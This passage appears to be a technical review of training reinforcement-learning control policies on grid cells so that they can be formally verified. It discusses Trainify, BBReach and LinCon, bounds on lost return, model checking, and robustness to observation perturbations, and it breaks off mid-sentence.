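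5. Draw a batch from the buffer and update the weights with the usual DQN rule, which moves $Q(c,a)$ towards $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(c',a')$.
6. Continue from $s'$ until the episode ends.

In step 3 the environment keeps the car's exact state rather than rounding it to the centre or edge of its cell, so rounding errors affect only the choice of action and don't build up in the simulation. Jin and colleagues (2021) made the same change to DDPG and PPO, and no others. A developer who plans to split cells later may prefer to store exact states in the buffer and map them to cells when drawing a batch, since stored cells go out of date after a split.

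Tian and colleagues moved the mapping into the network. They inserted a layer of $2n$ units between the input and the first hidden layer, and each unit computes one bound with the rounding formula. Each unit's incoming weight is 1 from the matching state component and 0 from all others, and these weights stay frozen during training. The network still takes an ordinary state with $n$ components, so existing training code needs no changes. The formula requires an evenly spaced grid, so this version doesn't use an R-tree.

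The frozen layer added between 0.8 and 7.6 seconds to training runs that otherwise took 3 to 50 seconds. *Trainify*'s overhead varied more. An iteration took 2% to 5% longer on Mountain Car but about twice as long on Tora, a task in which a rotating arm must steady a cart on a spring. Jin and colleagues (2022) attribute the extra time to cell lookups. Other factors must also affect training time, because some of their smaller tasks trained faster with cells.

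### One action for the whole cell

Write $\phi$ for the mapping from states to cells and $N$ for the network. The policy is $\pi(s)=N(\phi(s))$, so

$$\phi(s)=\phi(s')\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\pi(s)=\pi(s').$$

All states in a cell get the same action. Both the verification and the hoped-for robustness depend on this. A verifier, for example, can find the action for a whole cell by running the network once.

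The property holds even for a network with random weights, because the network's only input is the cell's bounds. It applies to the finished policy, not to random exploratory actions. For a stochastic policy, such as one trained with PPO, the states in a cell share action probabilities instead of one fixed action.

Ordinary policies also tend to choose the same action throughout a region of neighbouring states, at least when they pick from a short list of actions. But finding the borders of these regions in a trained network takes a lot of computation, and with real-valued actions the regions may not exist, since every state can have its own action. Tian and colleagues therefore fix the regions before training.

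For real-valued actions, a policy that assigns one action to each cell is a step function. If the ideal force rises by $k$ for each unit of some state component, a constant force that is exactly right in the middle of a cell of width $d$ is off by $kd/2$ at the edges. Later work by the same group, *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-Wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, trains a set of linear control policies instead. A linear policy can follow the slope, so it needs fewer regions for the same accuracy, but the states in a region no longer share one action.

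### What coarse cells hide

A cell is too coarse when it contains states that need different actions, because the policy has to take the same action in all of them. In Mountain Car, for example, take the cell with positions from 0.2 to 0.4 and velocities from 0 to 0.02. A stationary car at 0.39 can barely reach the flag if it keeps pushing right, but one at 0.21 will roll back whatever it does, so it should push left to start its run-up sooner.

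Coarse velocity cells can make the task impossible. If a single cell covered all velocities, the engine's push would depend only on the car's position. The engine would add energy as the car crossed a stretch of track in one direction and remove the same amount when the car came back. One climb at full throttle isn't enough to reach the flag, so the car would keep swinging back to where it started, and more training wouldn't help.

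The placement of the grid lines can matter more than their number. Two velocity cells are enough if they meet at zero, because the policy can then push in the direction of motion, which solves the task. Seven cells of width 0.02 starting at −0.07 are worse for this purpose. The middle cell runs from −0.01 to 0.01, so any push chosen for it slows the car when it is moving the other way.

Cells also make learning harder because the sequence of cells is not a Markov decision process, even though the sequence of exact states is. Suppose two cars are in the cell $([0,0.2],[0,0.02])$, both with velocity 0.01 and both pushing right at every step. The one at position 0.19 enters the next position cell after two steps. The one at 0.01 stops before reaching 0.04 and is rolling back by the seventh step. The buffer then contains the same cell and action with different outcomes, although the dynamics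 are deterministic. The current cell does not determine the probabilities of what happens next, because the earlier cells carry extra information about where the car is within it.

Kara and colleagues treat this as a partially observed problem in which the agent observes only the cell. They prove that Q-learning with one table entry per cell-action pair still converges if exploration visits every pair infinitely often and settles into a stable long-run pattern. It converges to the solution of an averaged problem, in which a cell's rewards and transitions are averages over its states, weighted by how often exploration visits them. Two exploration strategies can therefore produce different policies on the same grid. Giving the policy several recent cells and actions would recover some of the lost information, but a verifier would then have to check sequences of cells instead of single cells.

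### Bounds on the lost return

*Trainify* justifies training on cells by appeal to a theory of abstraction by David Abel, which shows that merging similar states need not cost much return. In its basic form, by Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, two states may be merged only if their optimal Q-values differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every action. (This $\varepsilon$ measures a difference in value, not a perturbation.) If the agent solves the merged problem perfectly and uses the result in the original one, its loss from any starting state is at most

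$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The proof starts from the fact that averaging over merged states shifts a Q-value by at most $\varepsilon$ per step, so the discounted sum of these shifts is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The best action's Q-value could therefore be too low by that amount and another action's too high by the same amount, so the chosen action is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ worse than the best. The agent may lose this much at every step, so its total discounted loss is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$.

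With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.95$, the bound is $800\,\varepsilon$. No return can exceed 20, so the bound is uninformative once $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.025. Abel and colleagues merged states in five small tasks with this discount factor. In Taxi, where the agent picks up passengers and takes them to their destinations, the return stayed at its maximum until $\varepsilon$ was between 0.02 and 0.025 and then dropped sharply. The agent collects no reward once merging removes a distinction it needs to finish the task. In a randomly generated task with many nearly optimal policies, the return declined gradually. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Abel's dissertation, also finds that a larger $\varepsilon$ gives fewer states and a greater loss, at a rate that differs between tasks.

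Mountain Car has a single goal, so it resembles Taxi more than the random task. A developer who widens the cells step by step should therefore expect a sudden failure without a gradual decline first.

The theorem doesn't directly cover the cells used by Jin and colleagues. It assumes finitely many states and applies to abstractions that merge states with similar values, whereas a grid merges states that are close together. Neighbouring states can have very different values, as in the traffic light example.

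Kara and colleagues prove a bound for grids on continuous states. Let $\bar L$ be the largest distance between two states in the same cell. Suppose the reward changes by at most $\alpha_c$ per unit of distance, and that under the same action two states end up at most $\alpha_T$ times as far apart as they were. (For random dynamics, $\alpha_T$ limits a distance between probability distributions.) In a bounded state space, the loss is then at most

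$$\frac{2\alpha_c}{(1-\gamma)^2(1-\gamma\alpha_T)}\,\bar L .$$

Halving all the cell widths halves the bound but multiplies the number of cells by $2^n$, which is 4 for Mountain Car and 16 for CartPole. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\alpha_c=\alpha_T=1$, the constant in the bound is 2,000, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound is informative only for cells less than 0.005 across.

The formula also requires $\gamma\alpha_T<1$, which Mountain Car violates at common discount factors. Near the top of the right-hand hill, the distance between two neighbouring cars can grow by about 9% per step, so $\gamma\alpha_T$ is at least 1.08 for $\gamma=0.99$. A weaker theorem needs only continuous rewards and dynamics, and it guarantees that the loss vanishes as the cells shrink, but it gives no rate. Even this theorem doesn't strictly apply, because the reward in Mountain Car jumps at the flag. Both results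 are for tabular Q-learning, and a neural network adds its own approximation errors. The theory therefore supports the expectation that fine cells reduce return only slightly, but a developer can't use it to determine how fine the cells need to be.

### Choosing the cell width

The cell width is the main decision in this method. Narrower cells let the policy distinguish more states but give the verifier more cells to check. Mountain Car has $180\times140=25{,}200$ cells at widths of 0.01 for position and 0.001 for velocity. At widths of $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-6}$, it has about $2.5\times10^{10}$.

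For each task, Jin and colleagues (2021) trained policies ten times at each of three settings. The table lists the widths in the order of the state's components.

| Task | Coarse | Intermediate | Fine | Effect on return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.01 for all three | 0.001, 0.001, 0.01 | 0.001 for all three | Hardly any |
| Mountain Car | 0.01, 0.001 | 0.001, 0.001 | $10^{-5}$, $10^{-6}$ | Finer was better |
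| CartPole | 0.01 for all four | 0.01, 0.01, 0.001, 0.01 | 0.001 for all four | Finer was better |

In a fourth task, in which four cars must drive close behind one another, a large penalty for collisions made the returns fluctuate heavily. The paper plots only average returns, so the spread between the ten runs is unknown.

The Mountain Car result is surprising because even the coarse grid has a line at velocity zero, so it can express the policy of pushing in the direction of motion, which is enough to succeed. The coarse cells may have made learning harder or ruled out the precise timing that saves the last few steps.

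For CartPole, the paper describes how to find a suitable width. The developer first trains an ordinary policy on exact states as a benchmark, then trains on coarse cells and refines them until the return steadily matches the benchmark. With a width of 0.01 for all four state components, the policy's return fell far short of the benchmark. Reducing the width to 0.001 for only the third component, the pole's angle, brought it close. The pole counts as fallen at about 0.21 radians from upright, so this change raised the number of intervals in the permitted range from about 42 to about 420. It multiplied the total number of cells by 10, whereas reducing the width for all four components would have multiplied it by 10,000.

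Refining one component at a time is therefore much better than refining the whole grid. A component that doesn't affect the decision needs only one interval. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a grid of ten rows and four columns in which the agent only has to move up. Merging each row into one state loses nothing, however many columns there are. Within a component, Kara and colleagues suggest narrower cells where the Q-values change quickly and wider ones where they change slowly or where the agent rarely goes. *Trainify* instead splits the cells where verification failed.

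The number of components limits verification more than training. Computing the bounds during training takes one rounding operation per component, however many cells exist, but the number of cells to check during verification grows exponentially with the number of components.

### Comparison with ordinary training

Jin and colleagues (2021) also compared policies trained on cells with policies trained on exact states, and the returns were similar by the end of training in all four tasks. However, they used the finest cell widths for this comparison. A million-step Mountain Car run can visit at most 0.004% of the $2.5\times10^{10}$ cells, so almost every cell is new to the network, much as almost every exact state would be. The result shows that doubling the inputs does no harm, but it hardly tests coarse abstraction.

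*Trainify* is more informative because it starts from coarse cells and splits them only where necessary. The returns below are averages over 100 episodes. B1 and B2 are two-dimensional systems that the policy has to steer into a target region, and "2 × 16" means two hidden layers of 16 units.

| Task | Hidden layers | Trained on cells | Trained on exact states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 2 × 16 | −112 | −116 |
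| Mountain Car | 2 × 200 | −110 | −111 |
| Pendulum | 3 × 128 | −131 | −133 |
| CartPole | 3 × 64 | 500 | 500 |
| B1 | 2 × 20 | −120 | −120 |
| B1 | 2 × 100 | −117 | −118 |
| B2 | 2 × 20 | −29 | −26 |
| B2 | 2 × 100 | −27 | −24 |
| Tora | 3 × 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Tora | 3 × 200 | 50 | 50 |

Training on cells gave a better return in four cases, an equal one in four and a lower one in two. Jin and colleagues (2022) call the differences almost negligible and attribute them to floating-point errors. That explanation is doubtful for B2, where both networks did about 12% worse with cells. Chance differences between training runs are a more likely cause of the small gaps, but the table doesn't report the spread between runs. The ties are also weak evidence of equal performance, because a CartPole episode ends after 500 steps, so two policies that never drop the pole score the same even if one balances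 it much better. The table rules out a large loss of return on these tasks, but not a small one.

Tian and colleagues provide the best evidence that wide cells can be enough. On each of seven tasks with two to six state components, they trained five policies with the frozen layer and five without it, and the average returns developed almost identically. Most of their cells were 0.1 or 0.2 wide. In a three-dimensional task called B4, with cells 0.2 wide, the policy had to bring the first component to within 0.05 of zero and the second to between −0.05 and 0. This target is smaller than a cell, yet the policy reached it from every permitted starting state, because the system keeps moving within a cell and a well-chosen constant action can carry it to the right place. However, the starting states in B4 spanned only 0.02 in each component, so the policy had to handle only a narrow range of trajectories.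 In a task with a wide range of starting states, the same action would have to work for many more situations within one cell.

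## Verifying the policy and refining the abstraction

A policy trained on cells has finitely many inputs, so a program can look up the action for each one and work out everything that could follow. After each round of training, *Trainify* builds a graph of where the policy can take the system and tests the graph against a list of required properties. It then splits the cells where a property fails and resumes training on the finer cells, repeating the process until every property holds.

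### From cells to a graph

Each node of the graph is a cell. An arrow from one cell to another means that the system may move between them in one step. The program puts the cell with the initial states in a queue and repeats four steps until the queue is empty:

1. Take a cell from the queue and run the network once on its bounds to get the action.
2. Find the lowest and highest value that each state component can have after one step, over all states in the cell. These values define a box.
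3. Draw an arrow from the cell to every cell that the box touches.
4. Put every touched cell that is new into the queue.

For an ordinary policy, a verifier would have to bound the network's output over the whole cell and then bound the dynamics over every action in that range, and the errors from the two bounds compound. A policy trained on cells has one action per cell, so the calculation doesn't use the network after step 1. Jin and colleagues (2022) can therefore verify networks of any type, and larger networks take hardly any longer to verify.

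The paper's example is the Mountain Car cell with positions from 0 to 0.2 and velocities from 0 to 0.02, where the policy pushes right with force 0.001. The paper's version of the task moves the car by its old velocity instead of the new one, so the next position lies between 0 and 0.22. The next velocity is $v+0.001-0.0025\cos(3p)$, as in Gymnasium's version. The cosine falls from 1 at position 0 to 0.825 at position 0.2, so the lowest next velocity is $0+0.001-0.0025=-0.0015$ and the highest is $0.02+0.001-0.0021=0.0189$. The paper prints a different range, −0.0035 to 0.0165, which matches a push to the left with the cosine fixed at 1. A car at position 0.2 with velocity 0.02 ends up outside the printed range, so a verifier that used it could miss real states. The error does not change the result here, because both ranges overlap the same two velocity cells, from −0.02 to 0 and from 0 to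 0.02. Combined with the two position cells, these give four arrows, one of which leads back to the original cell.

The paper's printed test for step 3 also needs a correction, because it checks whether an edge of the cell lies inside the box and so misses a cell that contains the whole box. The test should check whether the cell and the box overlap in every dimension, a search that the R-tree storing the cells supports.

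The bounds in step 2 come from SciPy, a general library for scientific computing. Its numerical optimizers can stop at a local maximum, and they round their results. A strict proof needs bounds that are guaranteed to enclose the true values, which interval arithmetic can provide.

### "Always" and "eventually"

A model checker is a program that tests whether a finite graph has a given property. Jin and colleagues (2022) write the properties in ACTL, a temporal logic in which every statement about the future concerns all possible paths. If $p$ and $q$ are conditions on a state, the main forms are:

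- $\mathrm{AX}\,p$: on every path, $p$ holds after one step.
- $\mathrm{AG}\,p$: on every path, $p$ always holds.
- $\mathrm{AF}\,p$: on every path, $p$ eventually holds.
- $\mathrm{A}(p\;\mathrm{U}\;q)$: on every path, $q$ eventually holds, and $p$ holds until then.

For Mountain Car, where $p$ now stands for the car's position, $\mathrm{AF}(p>0.45)$ requires the car to reach the flag. The safety property $\mathrm{AG}(|p-0.2|<0.05\rightarrow v>0.02)$ requires it to move right faster than 0.02 whenever it is within 0.05 of position 0.2.

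A property proved for every path in the graph also holds for the real system, because every real trajectory has a matching path. Suppose the system is in state $s_t$, which belongs to cell $c_t$. The policy takes the action for $c_t$, and the next state $s_{t+1}$ lies in the box that the program computed for that cell and action. The cell $c_{t+1}$ that contains $s_{t+1}$ therefore touches the box, so the graph has an arrow from $c_t$ to $c_{t+1}$. Repeating this argument from the initial state gives a path for the whole trajectory.

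The cells also need correct labels. A cell may count as safe only if every state in it is safe, and as having reached the flag only if every state in it has. Conditions with "if" need extra care. For example, a cell that spans position 0.15 is only partly near 0.2. A program that checked only cells entirely near 0.2 would skip this one and could miss a slow car in it.

The graph usually has extra paths that the real system can't follow, because the boxes are over-approximations. These paths can make a true property fail the check, but they can't make a false one pass, because ACTL leaves out statements that some path exists. A proof of such a statement, for example that the car can reach the flag, might rest on a path that exists only in the graph.

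To reduce the work of model checking, *Trainify* can merge all cells that agree in the components named in the property. For $\mathrm{AF}(p>0.45)$, this merges all cells with the same position, whatever their velocity. Every path in the original graph has a counterpart in the merged one, so a property proved on the merged graph also holds on the original. For a simple "always" property, merging doesn't change the result, because the merged graph contains the same reachable values of the named components. But merging can't prevent the full graph from becoming too large, because the program has to build that graph first.

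Merging can't work for Mountain Car's "eventually" property. The car has to back up the left-hand slope, so it passes some positions twice before reaching the flag. Once the velocities are merged, both visits map to the same node, and the graph contains a loop that never reaches the flag. The model checker then reports a failure even for a perfect policy, so the property can only be checked on the full graph.

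### Splitting cells and retraining

When a property fails, the model checker returns the cells in which it fails as counterexamples. *Trainify* halves these cells only in the dimensions named in the property, because halving all $n$ dimensions would replace each cell with $2^n$ cells. If $\mathrm{AF}(p\ge 0.45)$ fails in the cell above, the program splits it into two cells with positions from 0 to 0.1 and from 0.1 to 0.2, each keeping the full velocity range. For CartPole, whose property names the cart's position and the pole's angle, each failing cell becomes four cells instead of 16.

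This loop adapts counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a standard technique for verifying software and hardware. The standard version checks whether a counterexample is real before refining the abstraction. Jin and colleagues (2022) skip this check because confirming that the system can really reach a bad cell requires knowing the exact initial state that leads there, which the abstraction hides. They accept that some splits are unnecessary and cause extra rounds of training and verification, but argue that the finer cells improve performance.

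Splitting only the dimensions named in the property has a drawback that the paper doesn't discuss. The cell in the example has an arrow back to itself, so the graph contains a path that stays there forever, and $\mathrm{AF}(p>0.45)$ fails. A real car can't stay there, because even at full throttle gravity slows it by at least 0.001 per step, so it leaves the cell within 19 steps. Splitting by position never removes the loop, however narrow the pieces, because a slow car stays at nearly the same position and the next velocities still overlap the old range. Splitting the velocity range into pieces narrower than 0.001 does remove it, because every car then moves to a different velocity cell at each step. For such properties, either the initial velocity cells have to be narrow enough, or the program has to split dimensions that don't appear in the property.

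Retraining also changes the policy in cells that the program didn't split, so the program has to check every property again, including those that held before. The loop isn't guaranteed to end, because the counterexamples change the cells but not the reward. Finer cells allow the policy to choose a different action in the problem area, but if the forbidden action doesn't reduce the reward, the retrained policy may still choose it.

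### Results on six control tasks

Jin and colleagues (2022) trained two policies, one on cells and one ordinary, for each of 16 combinations of task, network and property. They checked the ordinary policies with Verisig 2.0, a tool that computes reachable sets for neural network controllers. Where the table has two numbers, the first is for the smaller network and the second is for the larger one. Times are averages per round of the loop.

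| Task | Required property | Policy on cells: verification time (s) | Ordinary policy: Verisig 2.0 result and time (s) | Ordinary policy: violations in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Reaches the flag | 27 / 29 | Verified, 46 / 3,709 | 0 / 0 |
| Mountain Car | Fast enough near 0.2 | 6 / 7 | Unsupported | 0 / 0 |
| Pendulum | Stays within 90° of upright | 1 | Unsupported | 0 |
| CartPole | Stays in range for $n$ steps | 3,266 | Unsupported | 12 |
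| B1 | Reaches the target | 89 / 66 | Verified, 5 / 28 | 0 / 0 |
| B1 | Stays in the safe region | 5 / 4 | Verified, 5 / 28 | 0 / 0 |
| B2 | Reaches the target | 1 / 1 | Inconclusive, 5 / 55 | 27 / 23 |
| B2 | Safe until it reaches the target | 1 / 2 | Unsupported | 0 / 0 |
| Tora | Stays in range for $n$ steps | 1,132 / 1,242 | Verified, 1,271 / 6,829 | 0 / 0 |

All 16 policies trained on cells passed verification, and simulation found no violations in any of them. Verisig 2.0 verified 8 of the 16 ordinary cases. Of the other eight, six involved properties the tool didn't support, and two, both on B2, were inconclusive. The two B2 cases and the unsupported CartPole case involved real violations, but simulation found none in the remaining five, so the results aren't evidence that half the ordinary policies were unsafe.

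The score of 16 out of 16 also follows partly from the design, since the loop stops only when the properties hold. The experiment shows that the loop did stop on all these tasks. The times confirm that network size hardly matters for policies on cells, whereas Verisig 2.0 took about 80 times as long on the larger Mountain Car network as on the smaller one. On B1, however, Verisig 2.0 was faster than *Trainify* at proving that the policy reaches the target. These averages don't give the total time, because the paper doesn't report how many rounds each task needed.

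A later experiment raises doubts about how reliably the method works. In *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024) retrained *Trainify* policies for the same six tasks and verified one property per task. The properties held on Pendulum, B1 and B2 but failed on Mountain Car, CartPole and Tora, the same results as for ordinary policies. On Pendulum the retrained policy had an average return of −329, whereas Jin and colleagues (2022) reported −131.

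The two experiments tested different properties. Yang and colleagues, for example, required that a car moving right at high speed through the bottom of the valley never pushes left. This rule applies to single decisions, and breaking it barely reduces the reward because the car can still reach the flag. They attribute the failures to *Trainify* having no mechanism to discourage forbidden actions. Yang and colleagues developed a competing method, but their explanation fits how the loop works. Their ordinary B2 policy also provably reached the target, whereas the ordinary B2 policies of Jin and colleagues (2022) often missed it. Differences between training runs can therefore account for some of the advantage in the table.

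### How the graph grows

The number of reachable cells limits the method far more than network size does. *Learning on Abstract Domains* (Jin et al., 2021) built the same kind of graph on fixed grids, with a limit of ten million cells. Pendulum needed about 1,100 cells and two seconds. Mountain Car needed 1.3 million cells and 19 minutes, even with starting positions confined to a range of 0.0001 instead of the usual 0.2. CartPole, with four state components, reached the limit after about four hours, and the platoon of four cars, with seven components, reached it after six. The search had found no violation by then, but the remaining cells could still contain one.

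The growth has two causes. A box about as large as a cell but not aligned with the grid touches two cells in every dimension, which makes 16 cells for CartPole and 128 for the platoon. The program then continues from the whole of each cell, even if the box touched only a corner. In the example above, the box covers less than a third of the area of the four cells it touches, so the car can't have reached most of the states that the next step starts from.

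Finer cells reduce this waste, so they don't always produce a larger graph. Jin and colleagues (2021) report in an appendix that they trained and verified CartPole policies with a limit of one million cells. The property required the pole to stay within 0.22 radians of upright and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre.

| Cell widths (position, velocity, angle, angular velocity) | Result | Cells visited | Time (s) |
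|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.001, 0.01 | Violation found | 450,000 | 710 |
| 0.001, 0.01, 0.001, 0.01 | Verified | 510,000 | 793 |
| 0.001, 0.001, 0.001, 0.01 | Verified | 350,000 | 456 |
| 0.001, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 | Limit reached | 1,000,000 | 1,347 |

Narrowing the velocity cells reduced the graph by almost a third, but narrowing the angular velocity cells as well pushed it past the size limit. Each row has its own policy, so some of the variation may come from training. With the official angle limit of 0.209 radians, verification failed in the first three rows and reached the size limit in the last. Those failures may be false alarms, because a box can extend beyond 0.209 radians even when no actual pole angle does.

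The CartPole property that *Trainify* later verified covers only a fixed number of steps. This is easier to prove than the original requirement that the pole never falls, so verifying it doesn't mean that splitting cells solved the earlier problem.

### Following boxes instead of whole cells

BBReach, the verification tool of Tian and colleagues, keeps the exact boxes that the system can reach rather than restarting from whole cells. It cuts these boxes along the cell borders so that each piece has one action. In one example, the cells are 0.1 wide and the box is [0.15, 0.25] × [0.15, 0.3]. The box overlaps four cells, so the tool cuts it into four pieces and runs the network once for each. It then uses Ariadne, a program for rigorous calculations with differential equations, to enclose the states that each piece can reach. With an action of 0.5 for 0.1 time units, the piece [0.15, 0.2] ×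 [0.2, 0.3] moves to the box [0.172, 0.232] × [0.25, 0.35].

Repeated cutting would soon produce a huge number of boxes, so BBReach merges neighbours into the smallest box that contains them. For example, it merges two 0.08 by 0.1 boxes that lie 0.01 apart into one 0.17 by 0.12 box, which has about 28% more area than the two combined. In the experiments, merging kept the number of boxes small and stable, whereas without it the number grew rapidly. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the number can still grow exponentially in the worst case.

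They tested BBReach on their seven tasks, with four networks each. The policy had to reach a target without entering an unsafe region. BBReach verified all 28 cases. Of two tools for ordinary policies, Polar verified 24 cases and Verisig 2.0 verified 11 of the 14 it could attempt, since it can't handle one of the two types of network. For an adaptive cruise control task with six components and a four-layer network, BBReach took 15 seconds, Polar took 677 and Verisig 2.0 took 2,617, all on one processor core. Polar was faster on some small networks. Each tool verified a policy trained for it, so the results reflect differences in training as well as verification.

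BBReach gives up some generality in return, because it follows the system for only a fixed number of steps. It can prove that every car reaches the flag in that time, but not that a pole stays up forever. *Trainify* can prove properties without a time limit because a path in its graph that returns to a known cell needs no further exploration.

### Linear rules within cells

*Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-Wise Linear Decision Neural Networks* replaces the constant action in each cell with a linear rule. The network still receives only the bounds of the cell, but it outputs coefficients, and the action is

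$$a=b+c_1x_1+\dots+c_nx_n.$$

On B2, the trained policy has four cells. In the one where both components lie between 0 and 2, its rule is approximately $a=-0.295-1.902\,x_1-1.944\,x_2$.

B2 needed four cells instead of 100 to reach the same return, CartPole needed 16 instead of 254, and a quadrotor with 12 state components needed one instead of 412. The quadrotor's whole policy is therefore a single linear rule for each control input, which makes it much simpler to verify. The tool, LinCon, verified all 26 cases it was tried on. It took 1,054 seconds to follow the quadrotor for 15 steps, while Polar and Verisig 2.0 ran out of time after two.

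With linear cells, a small observation error can now change the action even within a cell, but the change is easy to bound. Under the rule above, an error of up to 0.01 in each component changes the action by at most $0.01\cdot(1.902+1.944)\approx0.038$, provided that the false observation stays in the same cell. Under random noise, these policies were only about as robust as ordinary ones.

### Random policies and other training loops

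For a stochastic policy, a verifier can bound the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a given number of steps. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) does this for policies trained in the ordinary way. The action probabilities vary within a group of states, so the method computes a range for each and assumes the least favourable values. If the policy pushes left with probability between 0.2 and 0.4 in some group, and pushing left leads to a crash, the bound on the crash probability is 0.4. If the ranges are too wide to be useful, the method splits the group.

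*Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains the policy on cells instead. One run of the network then gives the exact action probabilities for a whole cell, so if the probability of pushing left is 0.3, the bound is also 0.3. The remaining uncertainty is which of the touched cells the system enters, and the verifier assumes the worst case. In the paper's experiments, this gave tighter bounds over longer periods than the best previous method.

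Other researchers use the verifier's results to change what the policy learns instead of what it observes. Yang, Zheng and Chen reduce the reward for forbidden actions. Their program also measures how far the policy is from satisfying a failed property by relaxing the property until it holds. If an output should be above 0 but the verifier can only prove that it is above −5, the gap is 5, and a later gap of 2 indicates progress. Raviv, Vistuch and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Formal Verification*, use the verifier as an expert that corrects the policy wherever it fails. On two grid puzzles, Frozen Lake and Sokoban, this reduced the number of training episodes by up to 70%. Such corrections could be combined with *Trainify* to supply the missing incentive to avoid a forbidden action.

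### What the proof covers

A successful check in *Trainify* certifies the closed-loop system for every trajectory from the initial cell, as long as the equations describe the real system and the policy observes the true state. So the certificate doesn't cover an adversary who falsifies the observation.

Jin and colleagues (2021) include a perturbation $\epsilon$ in their graph to account for gusts of wind or errors in the equations, which move the system to a slightly different true state. After computing the box of next states, their program widens it by $\epsilon_i$ on each side in dimension $i$. The perturbation does not affect the policy's observations, so the policy observes the true state correctly and takes the action meant for it.

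In the amber-light example, if a gust pushes the car past the point where it can still stop, the policy observes this and correctly drives on. But if the car can still stop and the observation wrongly places it past that point, the policy drives on when it should brake.

### A graph for false observations

None of these papers builds a graph that covers false observations, but the same reasoning shows how to do it. The nodes still stand for the true state. For each cell $c$, the program collects every cell that the policy might receive instead:

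$$K_\varepsilon(c)=\{c' : \text{some } s\in c \text{ and } \hat s\in c' \text{ satisfy } \max_i|s_i-\hat s_i|\le\varepsilon\}.$$

It then looks up the action $N(c')$ for each $c'$ in this set, computes the box that this action can reach from the true cell $c$, and draws arrows from $c$ to every cell the box touches.

Only one step of the proof changes. If the true state $s_t$ is in $c$ and the adversary presents $\hat s_t$ in $c'$, the policy takes the action $N(c')$. The next true state lies in the box for that action, so the graph has an arrow to its cell. Every trajectory under attack therefore has a matching path in the graph. The arrows include every choice the adversary has at every step, so an ACTL property that holds on this graph also holds against an adversary who plans ahead or remembers the past.

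If $\varepsilon$ is smaller than the cell width, then in each dimension a state in $c$ can appear to be in $c$ or in the neighbouring cell on either side. This gives up to $3^n$ cells, which is 9 for Mountain Car, 81 for CartPole and 531,441 for the quadrotor. The network still runs only once per cell, because the program can store the results. Cells with the same action also share a box, so a policy with three available actions needs at most three boxes per cell. If all the neighbours have the same action as $c$, the attack adds no arrows.

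In the Mountain Car example, suppose the policy pushes right in the cell with velocities from 0 to 0.02 and left in the cell below it. The adversary can shift the observed velocity by 0.003, so the program adds a push to the left, which gives a next velocity between −0.0035 and 0.0169. This box is larger than necessary, because only a car slower than 0.003 can appear to be moving left. If the program applies the left push only to those cars, their next velocity lies between −0.0035 and −0.00006, so they are all moving left by then.

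A graph of true states can cover false observations without letting the errors add up from step to step, because a false observation can move the car only through the policy's action. The existing program of Jin and colleagues (2021) could also cover false observations if its nodes stood for observed states, but its graph would treat the errors as if they could add up. Each observation would differ from the predicted one because of both the old error and the new one, so the program would have to widen the boxes by roughly $2\varepsilon$ and require every property to hold with a margin of $\varepsilon$. With a velocity error of 0.003, the graph would allow the observed velocity to drift by 0.006 per step, six times what the engine can achieve, and almost every property would fail.

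Splitting cells makes the check against false observations harder. Once the cells are narrower than $\varepsilon$, a false observation can fall beyond the neighbouring cells, and the number of cells it could fall in rises to $2\lceil\varepsilon/d\rceil+1$ per dimension for cells of width $d$. Velocity cells 0.001 wide are narrow enough to begin removing the loops that block a proof of reaching the flag, but at that width an error of 0.003 can make a car appear to be in any of seven velocity cells.

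## How much perturbation a cell can absorb

One could prove that a policy withstands an attack by using a graph that includes false observations. Jin and colleagues (2022) expect some robustness even without such a proof, because a slightly perturbed state often falls in the same cell as the true state and so gets the same action, which means the perturbation is "absorbed by the abstract state". The argument is sound for every perturbation that stays within the cell. How much it helps depends on how often perturbations stay there and on what the policy does when one crosses into another cell.

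### A measure that needs no network

In *Abstraction-Based Training and Verification of Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems*, a summary of the group's work, Min Zhang defines "probabilistic robustness" as the probability that a perturbed state falls in the same cell as the original. This probability depends only on the cells and the perturbation, so a developer can compute it before training. Zhang reports a proof that it rises with cell width, and concludes that developers can trade return for robustness by adjusting the width. Zhang attributes the proof to a 2022 manuscript by Zhi, Tian and others, which the group seems never to have published.

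*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) instead applies the term to a trained model, where it means the chance that a random perturbation leaves the model's output unchanged. For a policy trained on cells, this chance is at least as high as the one computed from the grid, because the network may choose the same action in two neighbouring cells. Neither number measures resistance to an attacker, who can choose the worst perturbation. *Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Robustness* (Zhang et al., 2025) treats resistance to random and to worst-case perturbations as separate training goals.

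### The chance of staying in the cell

Zhang's summary gives no formula, so the derivation here is independent of it. Suppose one component of the true state is equally likely to be anywhere in a cell of width $d$. An error of size $|\delta|$ pushes it over an edge if it lies within $|\delta|$ of the edge in that direction, which has probability $|\delta|/d$. If the error is uniform between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, its average size is $\varepsilon/2$. The observation therefore stays in the cell with probability

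$$P_{\text{noise}}=1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2d}\qquad(\varepsilon\le d).$$

An attacker chooses the direction and uses the full budget. This fails only if the state is more than $\varepsilon$ away from both edges, so the share of states in which no attack can change the cell is

$$P_{\text{attack}}=1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{d}\qquad(\varepsilon\le d/2).$$

For larger budgets, the attacker can always move the observation into another cell. Dividing $\varepsilon$ by $d$ shows that an attacker moves the observation out of its cell four times as often as uniform noise with the same budget.

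With $n$ components, all of them have to stay in their intervals. If the positions within the cell and the errors are independent, the probabilities multiply. For $\varepsilon=d/10$ this gives:

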